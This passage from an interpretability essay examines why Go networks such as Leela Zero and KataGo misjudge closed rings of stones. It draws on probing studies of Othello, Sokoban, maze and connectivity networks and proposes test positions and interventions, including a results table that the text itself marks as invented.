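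In the larger Qwen model, a probe identified whose turn it was with perfect accuracy before and after the training. But pushing the model's activations along a middle-layer direction for the turn did not change its move.

A test with boards that no legal game can reach gave a similar result. Probes distinguished these from legal boards perfectly at every layer tested, yet the models made ordinary moves on both. A Go network could likewise contain a signal that distinguishes closed rings from open ones and still evaluate both the same way.

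The study also tested whether the models applied the same method consistently. Rotating or reflecting a tic-tac-toe board rotates or reflects its best moves too. The models chose corresponding moves only about 57 per cent of the time, even when their training had included every version of the board. A perfect player could also score below 100 per cent, because some boards have several equally good moves, but a figure this low suggests that the models had learned little about the symmetry.

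These were small models that read the board as text, and the researchers examined only 11 of the 28 layers, so a Go network wouldn't necessarily have the same failures.

### An accurate board from local rules

Even a network that uses an accurate representation may not have computed it with a general algorithm. The best example is Othello-GPT, which *Emergent World Representations* introduced. In Othello, a player who places a disc flips every line of enemy discs between it and another of the player's discs. Othello-GPT receives only a list of moves, such as A4, without the board or the rules, and has to predict which moves are legal next.

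*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* used the version of Othello-GPT trained on random legal moves, so the training games contained no strategy to learn. Predicting legal moves still requires information about the discs' colours, some of which change every turn.

Probes can read the disc colours from the Othello network's activations, as the section on probes described. Both studies also edited the network's internal board to change a disc's colour, and the network's predictions changed to match. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models. They report up to 99 per cent accuracy in matching the models' activations to the board without labelled examples, and call this considerably stronger evidence that such models learn the board.

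According to a later analysis of Othello-GPT, the network works out the board using many local rules rather than one general procedure. A general procedure would start at the new disc, move in each of the eight directions over enemy discs until it reached one of the player's own, and flip the discs in between. A local rule might flip enemy discs on B4 and C4 only when the player has just moved at A4 and already has a disc on D4. It would not apply to the same pattern one row higher.

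About a thousand rules of this kind would cover every flip that can occur on an Othello board, so a network could track the board perfectly without a general procedure. But chains in Go come in far too many shapes for a network to have a rule for counting the liberties of each, so local rules would have to combine somehow.

The Othello probes and edits would have succeeded with either method, because they test the board state the network arrives at, not how it computed that state. Similarly, if a probe reads the correct liberty count and editing that count changes the move, the network represents the count and uses it. The count could still come from a patchwork of rules, so researchers also have to test the intermediate steps. Freeborn thinks patchworks are common in deep learning and that competence is often spread over "locally reliable fragments" instead of a few reusable principles.

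### Plans that spread across a grid

Studies of Sokoban networks offer the closest parallel to counting liberties along a chain. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small walled grid and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The networks have three layers with 32 channels each and run through all three layers three times before every action. They use 3 by 3 convolutions, so information spreads from square to square as it does in Leela Zero. Unlike Leela Zero, they reuse the same weights on each pass.

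*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* used linear probes to read a plan from the activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether a box would leave it and in which direction. Adding the activations of the surrounding squares hardly improved the predictions, so the network stores most of its plan for a square in that square's activations. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the probes' predictions kept improving, as if the network were using the extra time to plan.

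The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probes' directions to the network's activations to block the short route in its plan and start the long one. In the third layer, this made the player walk the long way in 98.8 per cent of trials and push a box the long way in 80.6 per cent. Random changes of similar size did so in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent, respectively. The plans therefore affect what the network does. But the researchers inferred how the network makes these plans from examples in which routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets.

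In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found much of the mechanism in the weights of a similar network. Single channels contain the plan, so the researchers didn't need probes to read it. A high value at a square in a "push right" channel means the network plans to push a box right from there. Of the 96 channels, 59 hold parts of the planned paths.

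Here is a simplified example. A box at A has to reach the target at F, and each arrow marks a planned push to the right:

```
           A B C D E F
Start      > . . . > T
Round 1    > > . > > T
Round 2    > > > > > T
```

The first convolutions mark squares near the box and the target. One set of weights then extends the path forwards from the box, while another extends it backwards from the target, until the two parts meet. Leaving out some of the network's other operations, the rule for the "push right" channel *r* at square *i* is roughly

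$$r_i^{(t+1)} = \alpha\,r_{i-1}^{(t)}+\beta\,r_{i+1}^{(t)}+s_i$$

Here *α* and *β* are the forward and backward weights, and *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is positive near boxes and targets but negative at obstacles. Weaker connections between channels let a path turn a corner. If a path runs into a wall, the same weights carry the wall's negative value back along the path and erase it, making room for another route. When two routes compete, the channels for different directions suppress each other at each square until the stronger one dominates.

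Taufeeque and colleagues tested these steps by changing them. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. For a fairer comparison, they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the share fell by 41.3 per cent. When they removed the connections through which two directions compete, both routes stayed active. When they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a level on a 40 by 40 grid, though it had trained only on 10 by 10 grids. One level doesn't show how often the change would work.

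Directly editing the channels for the player's own movements also controlled the player better, making it take a chosen alternative action in 53.2 per cent of trials, compared with 20.7 per cent for editing along probe directions. The researchers explain that the earlier probes had also picked up channels that merely correlate with the plan. A liberty probe could likewise pick up channels that merely correlate with the liberty count.

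The explanation is incomplete. The researchers couldn't interpret 21 of the channels, and erasing the channels outside the plan still did some harm. But they found the main parts of the mechanism in four other separately trained networks, so the mechanism isn't peculiar to one training run.

The rule for extending paths resembles Wu's running totals, in that each square combines its own information with a message from its neighbours. This shows that a convolutional network can learn to pass messages along a path, but a plan is easier to pass on than a count, because marking a square as on the path twice changes nothing, while counting a liberty twice makes the total wrong. A Go network also has different weights in every layer, so researchers would have to find the corresponding step in each one. The probing study also reports signs of plans in a Sokoban player built from residual blocks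 like Leela Zero's, which is some evidence that such networks can plan without reusing weights.

The Sokoban network usually takes the shorter of two routes, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that its path channels don't record length. The network extends every path at about the same speed, so the shorter one usually connects first and is chosen. The researchers used this to make the player take the longer route. A Go network might similarly pick the right side in most capturing races without comparing two liberty counts, and its mistakes would then depend on the method it used instead.

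## Which experiments would separate the explanations?

Nobody appears to have tested these explanations against each other systematically. To do so, a researcher could start with boards that vary one feature of a ring at a time, then try the methods on small networks that contain a known procedure. It would make sense to change activations inside Leela Zero and inputs to KataGo only after those two steps.

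### A set of test positions

Every test board contains a black ring that White can capture, whoever moves first. The white stones inside have two eyes, so Black can't save the ring by capturing them. The researcher fills the rest of the board so that Black wins the game if the ring lives and loses if it dies. Leela Zero's value output then shows whether the network evaluates the ring as safe.

On half of the boards, White's wall around the ring is safe. On the other half, the wall has no eyes but has ten liberties that it doesn't share with the ring. The wall and the ring are then in a race, which White wins because the ring has at most six liberties. Overcounting liberties should mislead a network mainly in a race, because extra liberties can't save the ring from a safe wall. The black ring is placed against the edge of the board so that the wall runs from edge to edge. If the wall formed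 a ring itself, the network might overcount its liberties too.

| Feature | Settings |
|---|---|
| Shape | Closed ring, or the same ring cut at a corner |
| Length | 20, 30 or 40 stones |
| Liberties | 2, 4 or 6 |
| Place of the liberties | Mostly inside the ring, or mostly outside |
| Eyes | None, a partial eye that White can still break up, or one real eye |
| Preparatory moves that White needs | None or one |
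| White's wall | Safe, or in a race with ten liberties |

These settings give 432 combinations. With 20 boards for each, in all eight rotations and reflections, the network must evaluate 69,120 positions. At the speed of AlphaGo Zero's search, that would take about 17 seconds, so nearly all the work is composing the boards.

Each liberty should touch only one stone of the ring, so that errors at bends don't affect the results. The stones around an eye should connect to each other nearby. If they connect only the long way round the ring, as in the two-headed dragon, cutting the ring could change whether the eye is real. The preparatory move makes the number of moves to capture differ from the number of liberties.

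The set also needs large chains that are as rare as rings but contain no loop, such as this comb, surrounded by safe white stones:

```
O O O O O O O O O
O X X X X X X X O
O X O O X O O X O
O X O O X O O X O
O X O O X O O X O
O . O O . O O . O
O O O O O O O O O
```

The comb has sixteen stones and three liberties. Running totals would settle at the correct count after twelve rounds, because the ends of the outer teeth are twelve steps apart. The researcher should choose large branching chains that are no more common than endangered rings, based on counts of both in a sample of the network's self-play games.

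If *p* is the network's estimate of Black's chance of winning, the effect of closing the ring is

$$D=\ln\frac{p_{\text{closed}}}{1-p_{\text{closed}}}-\ln\frac{p_{\text{cut}}}{1-p_{\text{cut}}}$$

Black is losing on both boards, so *D* should be close to zero. If the network gives Black a 95 per cent chance on the closed board and 10 per cent on the cut one, *D* is about 5.1. The researcher should also record how often the network favours Black on the cut rings and combs, because an error that affects both boards equally doesn't change *D*.

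Leela Zero should be tested first because it has no liberty inputs. For KataGo, the best starting point is a network from before mid-December 2022, when its training began to include ring positions. Those positions varied liberties and eyes much as this test set does, so a later network might do well because it had trained on similar boards.

Two smaller networks would help test whether self-play causes the failures. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained both on a million games between strong human players. One has ten residual blocks, and the other has seven residual blocks with three transformer blocks among them. On 24 games from Wang and colleagues, what the paper calls the attack probability was 70.44 per cent for the first network and 23.91 per cent for the second. A network trained on human games can therefore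 be vulnerable too, so self-play is probably not the whole cause. But human players also rarely create endangered rings, so the failures may still come from a scarcity of rings in the training games.

### What each explanation predicts

Running totals make a numerical prediction. After *t* rounds on a ring of *n* stones with *L* liberties, the average total over the stones is

$$\bar T=\frac{(2t+1)\,L}{n}$$

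With 40 rounds, the averages are:

| Ring length | 2 liberties | 4 liberties | 6 liberties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 stones | 8.1 | 16.2 | 24.3 |
| 30 stones | 5.4 | 10.8 | 16.2 |
| 40 stones | 4.1 | 8.1 | 12.2 |

Against a wall with ten liberties, a network that relied on these totals would favour Black in the five cases above ten and White in the other four. A real network may carry out more or fewer rounds, which would move the boundary. But because the total depends on *L* divided by *n*, a 20-stone ring with two liberties should look as safe as a 40-stone ring with four, whatever the number of rounds.

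The next table gives the predictions for each explanation. "Error" means that the network evaluates the doomed ring as safer than it is.

| Test | Liberties counted repeatedly | Eyes counted repeatedly | Rule that closed walls are safe | Scarcity alone | Capture too far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More liberties | Error grows | No effect | No effect | No clear pattern | Error grows, on cut rings too |
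| Longer ring | Error shrinks | Little effect up to 40 stones | No effect | No clear pattern | No effect |
| Safe wall instead of a race | Error nearly disappears | No effect | No effect | No clear pattern | No effect |
| Partial or real eye added | Little effect | Error appears or grows | No effect | No clear pattern | Little effect |
| Preparatory move added | Little effect | No effect | No effect | No clear pattern | Error grows, on cut rings too |
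| Equally rare branching chains | Correct | Correct | Correct | Wrong as often as rings | Wrong if capture is distant |
| Liberty probe in later layers | Rises past the true count | Correct | Correct | Unreliable on all rare shapes | Correct |

More liberties should increase the error whether the network counts them repeatedly or the capture lies too far ahead, because each extra liberty also delays the capture. The preparatory move helps separate these two explanations because it adds delay without adding a liberty. But if the network keeps running totals of fighting liberties, a preparatory move would also increase the total, and only the comparison with cut rings would separate them.

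A second test of the search horizon is to switch search on and record how many visits the program needs to find the right move. If distance is the problem, that number should fall as the capture comes nearer and be the same for closed and cut rings. Wang and colleagues examined six positions in which the capture came only three moves after KataGo's decisive mistake. KataGo chose wrongly in all six with 5,000 visits, in four with 100,000 and in one with 500,000. Even a nearby capture can therefore take a lot of search to find, but without cut versions of those boards, it is unclear how much the ring contributed.

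Eye counting and a rule about closed walls are also hard to tell apart, because neither depends on liberties or on the safety of White's wall. Adding an eye should distinguish them, unless the network already treats some ordinary part of the ring as a partial eye.

A cap on the running total would cause another ambiguity. If the network treats every total above eight alike, adding liberties may have no visible effect, which is also what we would see if the network had learned that closed walls are safe. The most useful boards are therefore long rings with only two liberties. Repeated counting would give these rings a total of about four, well below the wall's ten, so a network that counts this way should judge them correctly, while one that had learned that closed walls are safe would still misjudge them.

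Scarcity is compatible with every other explanation, so the table tests the stronger claim that only scarcity matters and the ring itself makes no difference.

### An invented result

Suppose a researcher runs the positions through Leela Zero without search. All the numbers in this example are invented. For rings without an eye, in a race with the wall, the average values of *D* are:

| Ring length | 2 liberties | 4 liberties | 6 liberties |
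|---|---|---|---|
| 20 stones | 1.9 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| 30 stones | 0.7 | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| 40 stones | 0.4 | 1.8 | 3.3 |

The error grows with the number of liberties and shrinks with the length of the ring. It is similar for rings with the same ratio of liberties to stones, at 1.9 for a 20-stone ring with two liberties and 1.8 for a 40-stone ring with four. A rule that treats all closed walls as safe would not produce this pattern, and its error on the 40-stone ring with two liberties should be much larger than 0.4.

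The network could produce the same pattern without passing totals round the ring, for example if it judged a chain by its average number of liberties per stone. In that case, it would judge the cut rings nearly the same way, so *D* would be close to zero throughout.

Making the wall safe lowers the average *D* from 2.8 to 0.2, as expected if the network counts liberties repeatedly. But even with a safe wall, *D* is 0.9 when the ring has a partial eye and 2.2 when it has one real eye. Overcounted liberties don't explain these values, so the network seems to count eyes repeatedly as well.

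The other invented results fit this reading. The preparatory move raises *D* by only 0.1 and has no effect on cut rings, so distance to capture isn't the main problem. The network favours Black on 58 per cent of closed rings, 5 per cent of cut rings and 4 per cent of combs, so rarity alone doesn't explain the errors either.

The most reasonable conclusion would be that Leela Zero keeps running totals of both liberties and eyes. This conclusion would rest only on the network's evaluations, so the researcher would next have to look for the totals inside the network.

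### What networks learn about mazes and connectivity

There is already good evidence that a trained network can approximate a procedure that works on inputs without loops and fails on inputs with them. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) studied DT-Net, a maze-solving network that applies the same layers repeatedly. Its training mazes were only 9 by 9 squares and contained no loops. With enough repetitions, it solved all 100 test mazes at every size up to 99 by 99.

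Dead-end filling is a simple way to solve a maze without loops. It blocks every square that has only one open neighbour, except the start and the finish, and repeats this until only the route is left. A loop has no dead end, so the method leaves it in the answer. Knutson and colleagues found that DT-Net also left loops in its answers. Its answers matched those of dead-end filling on 98.8 per cent of 143,000 mazes, including wrong answers on mazes with loops.

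But in all of DT-Net's training mazes, the start was itself a dead end. When the start could have several open neighbours, accuracy on 9 by 9 mazes fell from 100 to 72 per cent, although dead-end filling would still have solved these mazes. DT-Net had learned something close to dead-end filling, but not the full procedure. Varying only the loops would not have revealed this difference, so the Go positions need to vary in more than whether the ring is closed.

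*NeuralSolver* (2024) plots how a different maze network's internal state changes at each step. The changes suggest that the network works inwards from all the dead ends at once. The plots are more direct evidence of a procedure than a comparison of answers is, but they don't show on their own that the network needs those changes to solve the maze.

Knutson and colleagues also trained new networks on mazes with loops, which they created by giving each wall a small chance of being opened. Raising that chance from zero to 1 per cent greatly improved overall accuracy, especially for DT-Net. But networks trained on mazes with more loops were worse at solving larger mazes, and the researchers could not match these networks to a clear algorithm. KataGo's training on rings seems to have had a similarly mixed effect, improving many judgements without giving the network a general method.

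A second line of work tests whether networks learn which points are connected. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 nodes. The networks were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but they almost never got every connection right on graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes.

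The network failed even though it had enough layers. Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can solve connectivity when connected nodes are at most 3<sup>*L*</sup> steps apart. Two layers therefore cover nine steps, exactly the length of each chain. The network failed because the training graphs contained too many pairs that were further apart. On those pairs, it could reduce its errors with the shortcut of predicting that two nodes are connected if both have many neighbours. When the researchers trained it only on graphs within that limit, it learned the exact algorithm.

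That algorithm takes powers of a matrix *A*, whose entry for nodes *i* and *j* is 1 if they are neighbours or the same node, and 0 otherwise. The same entry of *A*<sup>*k*</sup> is the number of walks of *k* steps from *i* to *j*. A loop adds extra walks, but they don't affect the result, because any number above zero means the nodes are connected. A network that counts liberties, however, must count each liberty only once. It could learn correctly which stones belong to a ring and still get the number of liberties wrong.

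Networks also have trouble learning to tell which points lie inside a closed curve. *Do Neural Networks for Segmentation Understand Insideness?* (Villalobos, Štih and colleagues, 2021) shows that a small recurrent network can do this for any curve by flood fill. The network starts at the border of the image, spreads the label "outside" to neighbouring points, erases the label wherever it lands on the curve, then repeats these two steps. A single 3 by 3 set of weights is enough.

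Most trained networks did not learn a general method. Some reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy on the type of curve they had trained on, but networks trained on two types of curve failed on a third. Only recurrent networks trained on small images learned a solution that worked on almost any curve. Villalobos and colleagues explain that reusing weights lets a network break a long-range problem into local steps. Leela Zero doesn't reuse its weights, which may make a general method harder for it to learn.

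### Small networks with a known procedure

If a probe finds no running totals in Leela Zero, either the network doesn't keep them or the probe can't detect them. To rule out the second possibility, researchers should first test the probing method on small networks that do keep running totals.

A suitable network could have ten residual blocks and play on a 13 by 13 board, with only the stones as input. The researcher would train each of its 20 convolutions to produce the totals for one round of the rule, including the wrong totals it gives on rings. On a sixteen-stone ring with three liberties, the average total after 20 rounds should be about 7.7.

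A comparison network trains in the same way but receives one more input, which marks a stone in each ring where the messages must stop, so it passes totals without counting any liberty twice. A colleague should prepare both networks without telling the researcher which is which. If the researcher can't distinguish them using probes and interventions, failing to find running totals in Leela Zero would be very weak evidence that it doesn't compute them.

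The researcher should also train networks only to output the correct final count. Rings could appear on 0, 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent of the training boards, with several networks trained at each percentage. Nobody would know in advance how these networks count. As with the mazes, the researcher can compare the networks' answers, including the wrong ones, with those that running totals would give, and then look for the totals inside the networks.

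These networks would test Wu's suggestion that running totals are a natural method for a convolutional network to learn. The suggestion would gain support if most of the networks that never see a ring develop running totals. If they instead learn many local rules, running totals become less plausible in Leela Zero too, because these small networks train directly on the liberty count and Leela Zero does not.

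The crucial test for networks that train on rings is on longer rings than those in their training data, because a small share of rings may be enough for a network to handle familiar sizes without learning to count on rings in general. The connectivity result suggests also comparing networks whose training chains are all short enough for 20 convolutions with networks that train on longer chains too. If longer chains encourage shortcuts, the networks trained only on short chains should do better on unfamiliar shapes.

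### Blocking and copying the count

The same interventions can then move to Leela Zero. The clearest one stops the count from passing through a single stone. Here are the sixteen-stone ring from the earlier calculation and its cut version:

```
    Closed                    Cut at B6
7   O O O O O O O         7   O O O O O O O
6   O X X X X X O         6   O O X X X X O
5   O X O O O X O         5   O X O O O X O
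4   O X . O . X O         4   O X . O . X O
3   O X O O O X O         3   O X O O O X O
2   O X X X X X O         2   O X X X X X O
1   O O O . O O O         1   O O O . O O O
    A B C D E F G             A B C D E F G
```

The researcher first fits four probes, one for each direction. The northern probe, for instance, predicts how many liberties the chain has beyond a stone's northern neighbour. This number is well defined on branching chains, so the researcher can train the probes on them. The researcher then sets all four readings at F3 to zero after every layer, so that F3 no longer passes on any liberties.

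If the network keeps running totals, this change should correct the count for the closed ring. The other fifteen stones would act as an open line with all three liberties on it, and their totals would settle at 3. On the cut ring, the same change should create an error, because it splits the line in two. The six stones from C6 to F4 would have a total of 1, and the eight from F2 round to B5 a total of 2. Random damage to the network is unlikely to correct the count on one board and create an error on the other in exactly this way.

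If blocking F3 has no effect, the network may be passing the count along another route. Successive 3 by 3 convolutions can carry information from F4 to F2 through the white stones at E3 and G3, so the researcher should also block it there. A stone at a corner of the ring would be a poor choice for this test because its two neighbours in the ring are diagonal to each other, so one convolution can pass information directly between them.

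In the second intervention, the researcher copies the four readings from the cut ring to the same stones in the closed ring. If the network keeps running totals, the result depends on which layer receives the readings, because later layers will go on adding liberties. Suppose a 20-stone ring has four liberties and the network performs 40 rounds. Without the copying, its average total would be 16.2. Copying the correct readings after round 30 leaves ten more rounds, which raise the average from 4 to about 8. Copying them after the last round leaves the average at 4.

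Later copying should therefore correct more of the error, until it comes too late to affect the evaluation. Copying the inflated readings into the cut ring should have the opposite effect. If the network counts eyes repeatedly, copying liberty readings should change little, and the researcher should repeat the experiment with probes for eyes.

### Editing KataGo's liberty inputs

Another test is to change KataGo's input marks for one, two and three liberties without moving the stones. The researcher should first confirm that the chosen version has these marks, and should also adjust the ladder inputs where necessary.

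Changing the mark on a ring with two liberties from two to one marks the ring as in atari, although the board still shows two liberties. The same change on an ordinary chain should make the network evaluate the chain as much more endangered. The researcher should measure the effect on ordinary chains first, because an impossible input might simply disrupt the network's predictions. KataGo's ownership prediction for the ring's own stones would be a good measure of the change.

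| Explanation | Blocking the count at one stone | Copying the count from the cut ring | Marking KataGo's ring as in atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberties counted repeatedly | Corrects the closed ring | Corrects it if late enough | Less effect than on a cut ring |
| Eyes counted repeatedly | No effect | No effect | Corrects the closed ring |
| Rule that closed walls are safe | No effect | No effect | Less effect than on a cut ring |
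| Scarcity alone | No consistent effect | No consistent effect | No consistent effect |
| Capture too far ahead | No effect | No effect | Same effect on closed and cut rings |

The atari mark rules out two eyes, but either repeated counting of liberties or a rule that closed walls are safe could override this input. The first two interventions can separate those two explanations. A researcher could also remove the mark for two liberties, so that the input indicates that the ring has at least four. This should make KataGo rate a cut ring as safer but change little for a closed ring that it already rates as safe.

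### What would refute the counting hypothesis

The hypothesis of repeated liberty counting makes predictions specific enough to be proved false. In Leela Zero, it would be wrong if the network misjudged closed rings equally often whatever their length and number of liberties, including long rings with two liberties in a race. It would also be wrong if probes recovered the correct count on closed rings in every layer while the value output still scored those rings as safe. There would be further evidence against it if blocking the count at one stone changed nothing, even with the neighbouring routes blocked.

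Any one of these tests could fail even if Leela Zero counts liberties. A cap on the count could hide the effect of extra liberties, a probe could read the wrong quantity, or the network could have a backup mechanism. These explanations would be hard to defend if all three tests failed in Leela Zero after the same methods had found running totals in the small network.

Such a result would leave open whether Leela Zero counts eyes repeatedly. It also wouldn't settle the matter for KataGo, which has different inputs and global pooling, or refute Wu's broader claim that the failures come mainly from convolution and a shortage of examples. To test that claim, researchers would have to train convolutional and transformer networks of similar strength on the same games, vary the share of rings, and see whether the convolutional networks need more examples to judge unfamiliar rings correctly.
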